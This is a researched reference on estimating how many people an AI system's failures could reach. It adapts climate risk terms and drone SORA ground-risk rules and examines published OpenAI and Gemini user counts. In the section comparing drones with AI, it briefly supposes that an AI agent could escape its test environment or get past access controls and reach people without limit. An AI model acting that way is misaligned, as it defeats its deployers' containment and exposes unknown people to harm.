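# Estimating How Many People Are Exposed to an AI System's Failures

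## What exposure means in a risk assessment

In risk assessment, exposure is the opportunity for a system's failure to reach someone, whether or not harm follows. For an organisation that deploys an AI system, the practical question is whom a failure would reach. A hospital that uses software to rank emergency patients by urgency can identify those people from its admissions list. This is harder for a company with a public chatbot, because its records contain accounts and messages rather than individual people, and almost nothing about the people its users later deal with.

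A system's failure rate is a poor guide to how often it will fail unless we also know how much it is used. A tool that fails once in a hundred uses will fail about once a decade if it is used ten times a year, while a tool that fails once in a hundred thousand uses will fail about 500 times a week if it is used fifty million times a week.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The vocabulary comes from the study of floods, storms and heatwaves, which splits risk into three parts. The hazard is the event or trend that may do damage. Exposure is the presence of people, livelihoods, ecosystems or assets in "places and settings that could be adversely affected", in the words of the IPCC's *Annex I*, the glossary to the sixth assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science. Vulnerability is their propensity to suffer from the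 hazard, which includes a lack of means to cope. PreventionWeb's *Exposure*, a page on a United Nations site about disaster prevention, writes the three as a product:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

An earthquake under an empty desert is a large hazard with no exposure, so it carries no risk. *Exposure* (2017), the official definition from the UN disaster office (UNDRR), suggests the number of people in an area as one measure of exposure.

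Risk is split into parts because the parts can change independently. *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020) tells the panel's authors not to write "flood risk" when they have only studied how often rivers flood. More frequent floods are a change in the hazard. Damage can still fall if people move off the flood plain or build better defences, and river management has lowered flood risk in many parts of the world. Anyone who holds one of the parts constant should say so. The same practice would help with AI. A deployer who retests a model after an update has learned about the hazard, but if the number of users doubled in the meantime, that alone may have raised the risk.

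Climate researchers later added a fourth factor, response, meaning whatever people do about the risk. *A framework for complex climate change risk assessment* (Simpson, Mach and colleagues, 2021) treats response as a separate factor because it can create risk as well as reduce it. Growing crops for bioenergy, for example, cuts emissions but can displace food crops. The IPCC adopted a version of this scheme, in which responses shape the other three factors. A chatbot filter that ends every conversation about self-harm would be a response that blocks bad replies but may leave a person in distress with no reply.

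### How the model came to AI

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use the three-part equation in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide for AI safety researchers. Their example is a chemical plant whose owner can reduce risk by using less dangerous chemicals (hazard), building far from towns (exposure) or giving the workers protective clothing (vulnerability). They call the equation notional and use the multiplication sign only to show that the parts interact.

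Legal scholars have developed the climate model further. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, object that the Act assigns these levels mainly by field of application, regardless of the circumstances in which a system is used. They propose assessing concrete scenarios instead, and breaking hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response each into its causes. Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, apply this approach to a tool that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. The hazards are the opacity of the model and poor or misused training data. Ethnicity, economic conditions and education make some people more vulnerable. Governance measures are the response.

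The items listed under exposure, however, are legal principles: culpability, equality, transparency and the right of defence. These are useful to a lawyer, but they can't be counted. To get a number, a deployer has to count the defendants whom the tool scores instead. Article 27 of the Act comes closer to this. It requires certain deployers of high-risk systems to assess, before use, the likely harm to particular categories of people, and to state the period and frequency of use. This information can contribute to an exposure estimate, though the article does not require a head count.

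Other work on AI risk merges exposure with another term, which makes exposure hard to recover. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows system safety engineering, which defines risk by a hazard's severity and likelihood. In one example, it rates the severity of a language model's biased output as "critical", and the description of that rating combines how bad the injuries are with how many people suffer them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a structured survey of 272 experts, defines vulnerability as exposure and sensitivity together. The experts judged AI users extremely vulnerable to the centralisation of power, but the rating alone doesn't show whether they meant that users depend heavily on AI, would suffer badly, or both.

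*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the definition at the head of this section. It defines exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur" and uses it to interpret trends in incident reports. This suits AI better than a definition based on land area, because drone regulators can count the people under a flight path, but a chatbot has no such area. The opportunity for harm also exists before anything has gone wrong, so a deployer can estimate exposure for a system that has had no incidents or hasn't been released. The paper also points out that without a separate figure for exposure, you can't tell whether a system has become more dangerous or more widely used.

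In a risk assessment of an AI system, a hazard is a way the system can fail, or someone can misuse it, that could cause harm. Vulnerability is how likely a failure is to harm a person it reaches, and how severe that harm would be. The exposed population is everyone a failure could reach within a stated period.

### Who stands where

Several parties are usually involved between a model and the person it harms. The developer builds the model. The deployer, who may also be the developer, puts a system into use. A user operates the system or converses with it. A third party is someone who doesn't use the system but whom it can affect. A downstream system is a product or service that relies on another organisation's model.

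In the hospital example, suppose one company trains a language model, a software firm builds a triage tool on top of it, and the hospital buys the tool for its emergency department. The tool is a downstream system, the hospital is the deployer, the nurse who types in the symptoms is the user, and the patients are third parties. If forty nurses use the tool and 2,000 patients pass through in a week, counting users gives forty and misses nearly everyone a wrong ranking could hurt. If the patients typed in their own symptoms on a tablet, they would be users and the user count would be about right, even though the model and the danger would be the same.

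### Could be reached, was reached, was hurt

Public discussion of AI harm runs together four groups of people whose sizes can differ by orders of magnitude. In the hospital they look like this:

- **People whom a failure could reach.** All 2,000 patients whom the tool ranks in the week. This is the exposed population.
- **People at raised risk.** Those among the 2,000 with a higher chance of harm than the rest, such as patients with unusual symptoms or patients who cannot speak up when the queue passes them by. A deployer can count them before any failure happens.
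- **People whom a failure did reach.** The patients whom the tool ranked wrongly, perhaps twenty of them. Most may come to no harm, because a nurse overrules the ranking or the wait turns out not to matter.
- **People who suffered harm.** Those who got worse because they waited too long, perhaps two.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, similarly distinguishes between decisions that the system influenced, decisions that a failure affected and decisions that ended in harm. It warns that exposure is not an estimate of loss. The most common mistake is to report the number of people at raised risk as the number of people harmed.

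The word "affected" adds to the confusion. Srivastava uses it for decisions that a failure touched, whether or not harm resulted. In disaster work it normally implies a consequence. *Disaster Risk Reduction Terminology* counts people as directly affected if they fell ill, lost property or had to leave their homes, and as indirectly affected if they suffered later from disrupted services. A statement that a fault "affected 20,000 people" could therefore mean 20,000 wrong outputs or 20,000 injuries.

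### Units of exposure

The right unit of exposure depends on the hazard. A triage system can produce a wrong ranking each time it makes a decision, so decisions are the natural unit. A chatbot can give a harmful reply in any conversation, so exposure is counted in conversations, and a person who holds fifty of them counts fifty times. For a driverless car, miles are the usual choice because the chance of a crash accumulates with distance. Dependence on a companion chatbot develops slowly over many conversations, so person-weeks (one person using the service for one week) fit better. A leak of stored records exposes each person in the database once, however often they log in, so the unit is people with stored records. That includes people who stopped using the app a year ago and no longer appear in the weekly user count.

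Mengesha and colleagues allow the same choice when they frame a question about incidents. The subject at risk may be people, conversations, pieces of content or whole deployments. Any of these works as long as the failure rate uses the same unit. Suppose a test finds that one conversation in 100,000 goes wrong, and the service has ten million weekly users who hold five conversations each. The correct estimate is 500 failures, which is the rate times fifty million conversations. Someone who multiplies by ten million users instead gets 100, which is five times too low but looks plausible.

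The unit of exposure also includes the time period. Ten million users a week does not add up to 520 million people a year, because most of them come back.

### The working formula

With the terms separated, expected harm is a product of four numbers:

expected harm = people exposed × contacts per person × chance of failure per contact × chance of harm given failure

A contact is one occasion on which the system could fail a person, counted in whatever unit suits the hazard. The last two factors come from *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026), which calculates the expected loss from a single automated decision as the chance of failure, times the chance that the failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, times the average severity of the harm. Multiplying by the number of people and contacts gives the expected loss for the whole deployment.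 Counting each case of harm as one, instead of weighting it by severity, turns that total into a number of people. A bruise and a death then count equally, so the assessor has to define what qualifies as harm before starting.

Two invented deployments show the formula at work, each over one week.

| | Triage tool | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 2,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Contacts per person | 1 | 5 |
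| Chance of failure per contact | 1% | 0.001% |
| Expected failures | 20 | 500 |
| Chance of harm given failure | 10% | 1% |
| Expected number harmed | 2 | 5 |

The chatbot harms more people in total, even though it fails a thousand times less often per contact and each failure is ten times less likely to do harm. The risk to each individual is still much lower with the chatbot, whose users each have a one in two million chance of harm in the week, compared with one in 1,000 for a patient. A regulator who cares about total harm and a patient who cares about the next visit can therefore both be right when they disagree about which system is worse.

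Because the factors multiply, an error in the head count distorts the risk estimate as much as the same proportional error in the failure rate. Deployers can measure failure rates by testing before release, but no laboratory test measures how many people will be exposed.

The formula covers only harm that follows from a failure. Srivastava distinguishes this from harm done by a system working exactly as specified and from harm done by someone misusing it. Misuse needs a separate calculation, which replaces the failure rate with the chance that anyone tries to misuse the system and the chance that they succeed.

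The result is also an average, so it doesn't show common-cause failure, in which one fault makes many copies of a system fail together. The triage tool's 1% error rate could mean twenty scattered errors every week, or ninety-nine weeks without errors followed by a faulty update that misranks all 2,000 patients and harms 200 of them. Both patterns harm an average of two people a week. Hospital staff could cope with the first without noticing it but would remember the second for years, so Srivastava asks for a separate worst-case scenario next to the expected figure.

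Using averages can underestimate harm when the people with the most contacts are also the most vulnerable. Simpson and colleagues describe this overlap for heatwaves, where low-income workers more often work outdoors and can also least afford to fall ill. Suppose that 1% of the chatbot's users hold 25 conversations a week and have a 20% chance of harm if a reply goes wrong, while everyone else holds about 4.8 and has a 0.8% chance. The averages across all users are still five conversations and 1%. The formula, run separately for the two groups, gives five people harmed in the small group and nearly four in the large one, so 1% of users bear more than half of the expected harm. The total is almost nine people harmed, compared with five when the formula uses the averages.

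A single head count, even an accurate one, is therefore not enough. The rest of this reference estimates the first factor, the number of people exposed, for each group, along with contacts per person where anyone has measured them.

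## How drone rules count the people underneath, and how far AI is similar

Aviation regulators already require operators to work out how many people are underneath before many drone flights, and public authorities publish maps for this. The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of aviation authorities from around the world, published the current edition, 2.5, in May 2024. SORA covers the middle category of drone flights, which are too risky to go ahead without permission but not risky enough for the aircraft to need certification, as an airliner does.

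JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) starts from a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. JARUS chose this rate so that drones would endanger bystanders no more than crewed aircraft do. The operator counts the people under the flight, and the count determines how often the operator may lose control of the drone. In the previous section's working formula, JARUS sets the expected harm, the operator measures the exposure, and these two values determine the allowable failure rate.

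The target protects only people who have no part in the flight, so it excludes a film crew that has agreed to work under a drone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adopted SORA for its member states, and under its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), these "involved" people should give informed consent and explicitly agree to take part.

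### From a flight plan to a risk class

The operator begins by drawing three zones, which together form the footprint. The flight geography is the space where the drone stays during normal flight. The contingency volume surrounds it and gives the pilot room to bring the drone back if something goes wrong but the drone can still be controlled. The ground risk buffer is the strip of ground around the contingency volume, where the drone should come down if the pilot loses control of it. As a first approximation, the operator can set the buffer's width equal to the drone's flying height.

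Next, the operator looks up the population density across the footprint and takes the highest value found anywhere inside it. That value, with the drone's size and top speed, gives the ground risk class. These are the classes for the three smallest of the five drone sizes:

| Highest density in the footprint (people per km²) | Up to 1 m, 25 m/s | Up to 3 m, 35 m/s | Up to 8 m, 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
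| Controlled area, no outsiders present | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | outside SORA |

Operators can lower the class by showing that fewer people are at risk. It drops by one or two points if buildings shelter the people below, one or two if the operator restricts when and where the drone flies, and one if the operator watches the ground during the flight and steers clear of people. Softening the impact, for instance with a parachute, lowers it by another one or two. Each point represents a cut in risk of about 90%. Measures that only reduce the number of people at risk can't lower the class below that of a controlled area, which already has no bystanders.

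The final ground class and a similar class for mid-air collisions together determine which of six assurance levels applies. SORA has 17 safety objectives, covering matters such as crew training, maintenance and aircraft design. At higher levels, the operator must meet more of them with stronger evidence. If the final ground class is above 7, the flight falls outside SORA and the drone will probably need certification.

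The footprint doesn't cover a drone that flies away. For that case, the operator examines a wider adjacent area. It extends as far as the drone could travel in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. JARUS uses the average density here instead of the highest, because a runaway drone could head in any direction. The operator also checks for very large outdoor crowds within a kilometre. The systems that keep the drone inside its footprint, which JARUS calls containment, have to be stronger when more people are nearby. In one JARUS example, a 2.5 m drone with a top speed of 30 m/s could get 5.4 km away, mostly over countryside and suburbs with 1,000 to 4,000 people per km². The lowest of the three containment levels is enough for that flight.

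### Where SORA 2.5 applies

SORA 2.5 has been in force in the European Union since 30 September 2025, the day after EASA (2025) published the decision adopting it. The decision left the older edition, 2.0, in force as well, and EASA has since added it to its consolidated drone rules.

National authorities have been phasing out the older edition. Finland's regulator, Traficom, has accepted only edition 2.5 for new applications since 31 March 2026, according to its *EASA has published the SORA 2.5 risk assessment methodology*. Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025) sets the same date for the end of Norway's transition.

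The United Kingdom has its own version, and UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* likewise sets its target for people with no part in the flight. sUAS News' *Navigating UK SORA* (2026) says the latest revision takes effect on 1 October 2026. *A Parametric Comparison of JARUS SORA 2.0 and 2.5 Ground Risk Models* (del Estal Herrero, Apter and Hristozov, 2025) says Australia and Canada have also recognised SORA, though this refers to the method in general, not specifically to edition 2.5.

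### How many people a crash would hit

To turn a density into a number of people, you also need to know how much ground a crash covers. The critical area is the patch of ground on which a crashing drone could kill someone standing there. EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) gives this formula for a gliding drone between 1 m and 8 m across:

critical area = 0.6 × [2r × (glide + slide) + πr²]

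Here r is half the wingspan plus 0.3 m, the radius of a person. The glide is the distance the drone covers while it drops the last 1.8 m, the height of a person. The slide is the distance it then skids along the ground before it is too slow to kill. The factor of 0.6 allows for obstacles in its way.

A 25 kg drone with a 3 m wingspan that comes down at 35 m/s and the standard angle of 35° glides 2.6 m and slides about 22 m along a strip 3.6 m wide. This gives a critical area of about 59 m², close to EASA's standard value of 65 m² for drones of this size. The standard values rise tenfold with each size, from 6.5 m² for a 1 m drone to 65,000 m² for a 40 m one. This is why a larger drone gets a higher class over the same ground. EASA allows a smaller figure for drones with rotors that drop steeply instead of gliding. A drone of this kind with the same size and weight as the first would cover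 about 24 m².

With a critical area of 65 m² (0.000065 km²) and 500 people per km², the calculation is:

people hit per crash = 500 × 0.000065 = 0.0325

allowed losses of control = 0.000001 ÷ 0.0325 ≈ 0.00003 per flight hour

That is about one loss of control per 32,500 flight hours. The calculation assumes that every loss of control ends in a crash, everyone is outdoors and everyone hit dies. At 50,000 people per km², a crash would hit 3.25 people, so the target allows only one loss of control per 3.25 million flight hours.

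The ground risk classes give somewhat different answers. Transpordiamet's *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, a document in the register of Estonia's transport authority, explains that each assurance level corresponds to an assumed rate of losing control. At level II it is less than once in a hundred flight hours, and each further level makes it ten times rarer. For a 3 m drone in airspace with little other traffic, the two methods compare as follows:

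| | Just under 500 people per km² | Just under 50,000 people per km² |
|---|---|---|
| People hit per crash | 0.0325 | 3.25 |
| Losses of control the target allows | 1 per 32,500 hours | 1 per 3.25 million hours |
| Ground risk class | 5 | 7 |
| Assurance level | IV | VI |
| Losses of control assumed at that level | 1 per 10,000 hours | 1 per million hours |
| Resulting deaths per million hours | 3.25 | 3.25 |

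In both cases the class is about three times too lenient, because each class covers a tenfold range of densities and these two examples are at the crowded end of their ranges. At the other end, with 50 or 5,000 people per km², the same assurance levels would give 0.325 deaths per million hours, about a third of the target. The classes therefore match the target only to within a factor of about three in either direction. JARUS describes the levels as sets of safety requirements and doesn't treat them as exact rates. Aviation regulators accept this much imprecision, so an AI exposure estimate that was equally imprecise could still be useful.

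### Disputes over the count

Even with a census, specialists disagree about how to count the people under a drone, including whether to use the highest population density or the average. Operators used to average the density along the route, according to Cernan, Denele and Markert, who wrote about SORA 2.5 for the consultancy Egis. JARUS considers averaging more suitable for crewed aviation, where the passengers face the risk throughout the flight.

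Using the average population density instead of the highest can greatly change the result. Suppose a 3 m drone spends 99% of its flight over farmland with one person per km² and 1% over a village with 4,000 people per km². The average is 41 people per km², which gives class 4, but the highest value gives class 6. The average is the better guide to how many deaths to expect over the whole flight. But it would also let the operator offset the danger to the villagers with time spent over nearly empty fields, which doesn't make the villagers any safer.

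The highest density also depends on the size of the squares on the map. Cernan and colleagues give the example of a house with four residents in an otherwise empty square kilometre. On a map with 1 km squares, the density is 4 people per km². On a map with 200 m squares, which JARUS suggests for flights up to about 150 m high, the square containing the house has a density of 100 people per km². For a 3 m drone, the smaller squares raise the class from 3 to 5, even though the population is the same.

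They propose averaging each of the densest squares with its eight neighbours, and using the lower class if the average falls into it. The step would be optional, because a denser neighbour can also raise the figure. Del Estal Herrero and colleagues add that the squares are poorly suited to very low flights, such as those for inspections and farming. Both groups include people from drone companies, which benefit from lower classes, but the arithmetic in the house example is correct.

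A more basic problem is that a census records where people live, which is not necessarily where they are when a drone falls. EASA's *Guidelines on static population density data* (2025) recommends a European map based on the 2021 census, which in effect shows everyone at home at night. Most drone flights will probably take place during the day, and the map doesn't count crowds in places where nobody lives, such as a full stadium or a beach in August.

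To solve this, EASA flags certain types of land, including parks, beaches, stations, sports grounds and industrial estates, and has each country assign each type a population density. These types make up less than 2% of the land, though drones may fly over them more often than that suggests. A single value for each type is still very rough. On industrial and commercial land, an analysis based on 2011 data found a median of 385 people per km² during the day, but one site in ten had more than 4,000 and the densest had almost 60,000.

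Operators can correct the map if they have evidence, for instance by checking a stadium's schedule before each flight. In one of EASA's examples, a beach with an assigned density of up to 50,000 people per km² might have 0.5 people per km² in winter. European researchers have mapped the population by day and by night for every month of the year, but only for 2011 and in 1 km squares.

The last problem, which would remain even with a perfect map, is that a target per flight hour does not limit the number of flights. Jiang, Blom and Sharpanskykh (2020), in *Third Party Risk Indicators and Their Use in Safety Regulations*, examined European and American drone rules and found that none added up the risk from many flights over the same area. They reviewed the previous edition of SORA, but edition 2.5 still sets its target per flight hour. If drones fly ten million hours a year over a country and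 exactly meet the target, they will kill about ten people a year even though every flight complies with the rules.

Jiang and colleagues suggest also calculating the yearly risk to someone who lives at a particular spot. If each flight has a probability p of killing that person, then after N flights the risk is:

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − p)^N

At a one in a billion risk per flight, 10,000 flights a year create a yearly risk of about one in 100,000. That is ten times the limit the Netherlands sets for populated areas around airports. The same gap would be more serious for AI, because use can grow quickly.

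### Applying the method to AI

The most useful part of SORA for AI is the order of its steps, which is to decide how much harm is tolerable, then count the people exposed, then work out how reliable the system has to be. The hospital triage tool from the previous section ranks 2,000 patients a week, or 104,000 a year, and one wrong ranking in ten harms the patient. If the hospital would accept at most one harmed patient a year, the tool may misrank no more than one patient in 10,400. The example assumed an error rate of 1%, about a hundred times that limit.

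The method suits a triage tool because a known set of patients passes through one department, somewhat like the people under a drone's flight path. A public chatbot is much less like a drone. How well the method works for a given system depends on five assumptions that are mostly reasonable for drones.

### Does a failure have a bounded footprint?

A drone's speed and battery limit how far it can fly, so JARUS can put an outer limit on the area to examine. A triage tool's reach is also limited, because it ranks only the patients on the hospital's list. A chatbot's reply can spread well beyond the person who receives it. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that two cleaning products are safe to mix, that person may try it, tell a neighbour, or post the advice on a forum where strangers find it years later. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) could affect people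 its deployer has never heard of, especially if it escapes its developers' test environment.

A drone's footprint is also partly a choice, because the operator draws the zones and then has to provide containment that keeps the drone inside them. A deployer can do something similar by limiting an AI tool to logged-in staff, cutting off its internet access or having a person approve each action. This supports the analogy for closed systems like the triage tool. But a drone whose containment fails will still run out of battery, whereas an AI system that gets past its access controls may face no further limit. For a public chatbot, it makes more sense to treat the users as the footprint and give a separate, rougher estimate of the people reached through them.

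### Can anyone count the people beforehand?

A town's residents live there whether or not a drone flies over them, but a new chatbot has no exposed population until it launches. The size of that population depends on the chatbot's price and marketing and on what else is available. A deployer can start from last month's records for an existing service but has to forecast for a new one.

The drone maps are less reliable than they look, though. The beach has 50,000 people per km² in summer and almost nobody in winter. But SORA requires only the right order of magnitude, and a company that can tell whether its product will have one million or ten million users next month knows about as much as a drone operator does. The company can also cap the number of users at launch, while a drone operator can't limit how many people are in a town. So this assumption is fairly reasonable for users. It is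 much less reasonable for third parties, such as the patients of a doctor who asks a chatbot for advice, because they don't appear in the deployer's records.

Counting people also makes sense only if they are much alike. In the critical area formula, everyone is 1.8 m tall and has a radius of 0.3 m. That is good enough because a 25 kg drone is dangerous to anyone it hits. But a chatbot's bad advice about fasting might have no effect on most users and seriously harm one with an eating disorder.

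### Are failures independent?

A rate per flight hour suits failures that happen one at a time. Many AI errors happen this way. For example, an unusual phrase in a patient's notes can lead to one wrong ranking without affecting the next patient. But thousands of hospitals might run copies of the same model, so one bad update could make every copy fail at once, in a common-cause failure. Drones can also fail together. For light shows and other events where many drones fly at once, JARUS recommends looking separately at faults that could affect all of them.

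When failures happen together, the expected number of people harmed stays the same, as the triage example showed, but the failure rate is harder to measure. Ten thousand flights by different drones are something like ten thousand separate trials. A million conversations with one version of a model can show how often it makes everyday mistakes, but they are closer to a single trial of whether that version has a fault that affects everyone. A deployer should therefore also report how many people rely on the same version at the same time, because a shared fault could reach all of them.

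### Is the harm sudden?

JARUS restricts SORA to brief events that can kill people. It excludes chronic harm, such as harm from long-term toxic emissions, as well as privacy, environmental and financial harm. This makes the results easier to check, because authorities hear about nearly every death. Some AI harm is just as sudden, such as when a self-driving car crashes or a medical system recommends the wrong dose.

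But SORA leaves out many of the harms that people worry about with AI, such as dependence on a chatbot, leaks of stored conversations and wrongly refused loans. Someone refused a loan may never find out that a system made a mistake, so the case won't appear in anyone's statistics.

These exclusions are defensible in SORA, because JARUS acknowledges that authorities may want to consider other kinds of harm and leaves those to other rules. An AI deployer could likewise use a SORA-style calculation for sudden harm and a different method for the rest, which is reasonable as long as the deployer does the second assessment. The two results can't simply be added together, because they use different units of exposure.

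### Did the people exposed have a choice?

Drone operators can leave out people who have agreed to take part, but EASA expects informed consent and explicit agreement. The rule doesn't justify an AI company leaving out everyone who accepted its terms of service. Doing so could exclude all of its users, who may be the largest group exposed. Someone who clicked "accept" has probably not learned how often the system gives dangerous advice, and a child or a person in a crisis may not be able to give informed consent at all.

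Jiang and colleagues define a third party differently, as someone who neither takes part in the flight nor benefits directly from it. By that definition, the emergency patients wouldn't be third parties, since faster triage benefits them, even though nobody asked them about the software. But people can benefit from a system without agreeing to its risks, and a count that leaves out the people who benefit would leave out most of a hospital's patients.

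A defender of the analogy can fairly argue that consent doesn't change the arithmetic. The critical area is the same for a film crew as for a passer-by, and consent affects only whom the target protects. An AI deployer can likewise count everyone and then set a stricter target for people who had no choice. It might reasonably accept more risk for adults who chose its product and understood its faults, but it would then need to know how many of its users fit that description.

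## What published user numbers count

A drone operator can look up the population on a map before a flight. An AI company's closest equivalent is its own user count. Outsiders have only the figures the company chooses to publish, usually round totals announced at a product launch or with financial results.

The two largest published user numbers came out a month apart. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), a summary of its September developer conference, refers to "our collective 1.2B weekly users". Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October that its Gemini chatbot app had passed one billion monthly users.

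OpenAI's word "collective" suggests a total for all its products. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), attributes the 1.2 billion to ChatGPT alone. It lists more than 35 million weekly users separately for ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's tools for office tasks and programming. That is only about 3% of 1.2 billion, so the ambiguity hardly changes the total. The distinction matters more for hazards specific to one product, such as an agent that deletes someone's files, where 35 million is a much better starting point than 1.2 billion.

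In an earlier announcement, OpenAI said its models reached "more than one billion active users". This figure is harder to use because the sentence quoted in CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* gives no time window. The exposed population would be very different if the billion were counted over a week rather than a year.

### Who counts as an active user

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts users as active if they sent a message in the seven days before the start of the month. A person who asked for one recipe that week counts the same as a person who talks to ChatGPT for three hours every night. This definition comes from a set of charts that exclude users under 18, and OpenAI may have used a different one for the 1.2 billion figure. Google's chief executive gave no definition when he announced 950 million Gemini users in July (Pichai (2026),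 in *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

The totals also count accounts or devices, which only roughly correspond to people. *What do people actually use ChatGPT for*, an article from the technology site Ars Technica, notes that OpenAI admits to counting some people twice, for instance when they use ChatGPT on several devices without logging in. Shared accounts cause the opposite error, because a family of four with one login counts as one user. Nobody outside the company knows how large either error is. If 5% of the 1.2 billion were duplicates, the true number would be 1.14 billion. That error would be small next to the factor of three that drone regulators accept.

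Counting only paying customers would cause a much bigger error. OpenAI's *Accelerating the next phase AI* reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and more than 50 million subscribers, or about one subscriber for every 18 users.

### Weekly and monthly counts

A service's monthly user count is always at least as large as its weekly count, but how much larger depends on how regularly people come back. Suppose a service has ten million users each week. If they are the same people every week, the four-week total is also ten million. If eight million come every week and the other two million are different people each time, the total is sixteen million. If nobody returns after their first week, it is forty million. When a company publishes only the weekly figure, the four-week total could be any of these.

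The weekly count is a close enough estimate of how many people are exposed to a fault that the company fixes after three days. If stored conversations leak, even the monthly count is too low because it leaves out former users.

Neither count measures how often people use the service, which is the second factor in the working formula (contacts per person). *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, economists at OpenAI and Harvard, gives one of the few public figures. In July 2025, 700 million users sent about 18 billion messages a week, an average of 26 each. This average can rise without the number of users changing. In a sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026, OpenAI found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. The sample left out people who sent nothing in their first 28 days.

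Something similar seems to have happened at Google. Pichai said the Gemini app's daily users had tripled in a year. Alphabet had reported 450 million monthly users in July 2025, so the monthly count roughly doubled over the same period. The share of monthly users who open the app on a given day must have risen by about 40%. Google hasn't published the number of daily users, so outsiders can't tell what that share is.

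### Why the two totals can't be added

It is tempting to add 1.2 billion and 1 billion and conclude that 2.2 billion people use one of the two companies' chatbots. The first problem is that the windows differ. The second is that many people use both services, and the sum counts them twice. The correct formula is:

people who use either = OpenAI users + Gemini users − people who use both

All three numbers have to cover the same month. Only the second is public.

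Anyone who used OpenAI's products in a given week also used them in the month around it, so OpenAI has at least 1.2 billion monthly users, if each account is taken as one person. The combined monthly audience of OpenAI and Gemini is therefore also at least 1.2 billion, even if every Gemini user is also an OpenAI user.

No maximum follows, apart from the number of people online. The 2.2 billion isn't a ceiling, because OpenAI's monthly total could be well above its weekly one. Here are some combinations, with invented values in the first two columns:

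| OpenAI monthly users | Share of Gemini users who also use OpenAI | Combined monthly audience |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 100% | 1.2 billion |
| 1.2 billion | 50% | 1.7 billion |
| 1.6 billion | 50% | 2.1 billion |
| 1.6 billion | 0% | 2.6 billion |

Neither company can work out the overlap from its own records. Researchers could, either by asking people which assistants they had used in the past month or by following the same people across several services. Comscore, which measures online audiences, already compares seven assistants in the United States. Rijo reports that ChatGPT's share of prompts there fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore didn't disclose how many people it follows or the margin of error, and a share of prompts doesn't show how many people use both assistants.

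The overlap between services often doesn't matter, though. For a fault in one company's model, that company's own count is the right one. Conversations can also be added across services without double counting, because someone who asks ChatGPT and Gemini the same question has had two conversations, and either could go wrong. A combined count of distinct people is needed for hazards that build up in a person across services, such as dependence on chatbots in general.

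### Assistants built into other products

The Gemini app's total leaves out many people who use the same technology in other Google products. When Alphabet reported 650 million monthly users in October 2025, 9to5Google's *Gemini app hits 650+ million monthly users as Google/YouTube reports 300M subscribers* (2025) took the figure to cover only the standalone app. According to Pichai, AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google Search, had more than a billion monthly users by July 2026, and in June 2026 more than 140 million people used Ask YouTube, which answers questions about videos.

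Adding these to the app's 950 million gives about 2.1 billion, but this again counts some people more than once. The overlap is probably larger here because one Google account works for all three products. The only safe minimum is the largest single figure, one billion. Google could work out the overlap between its own products, at least for people who are logged in, whereas neither Google nor OpenAI alone could work out the overlap between the two companies' users.

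People may also use a built-in assistant less deliberately than a chatbot, which they have to install or open. For example, someone who searches for a drug's side effects may find an AI-written summary above the results. Surveys can easily miss these people because they may not think of themselves as AI users.

Companies also publish token and download counts, which don't measure how many people use a model. Rijo reports that developers' use of Google's models rose from 7 billion tokens (fragments of text) a minute to nearly 32 billion in a year, while the app's users rose by 54%. The extra tokens could come from new customers or from existing ones giving the models longer tasks. People have downloaded Google's open Gemma models more than 900 million times, but a developer may download a model fifty times for testing or serve a million customers from a single download.

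### What the companies' own studies measure

Some companies also study what people do with their products. These studies are much more detailed than the headline totals, but they mostly report shares of messages or conversations and rarely count people.

The best-known paper is by Chatterji and colleagues, who found that "Practical Guidance", "Seeking Information" and "Writing" made up nearly 80% of conversations, and that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total. A deployer who tests a chatbot only on office tasks has therefore tested less than a third of its use. To study education and occupation, the researchers analysed a separate group of about 130,000 users and looked only at aggregated results.

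Sources report the size of the main sample differently. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives 1.5 million conversations.

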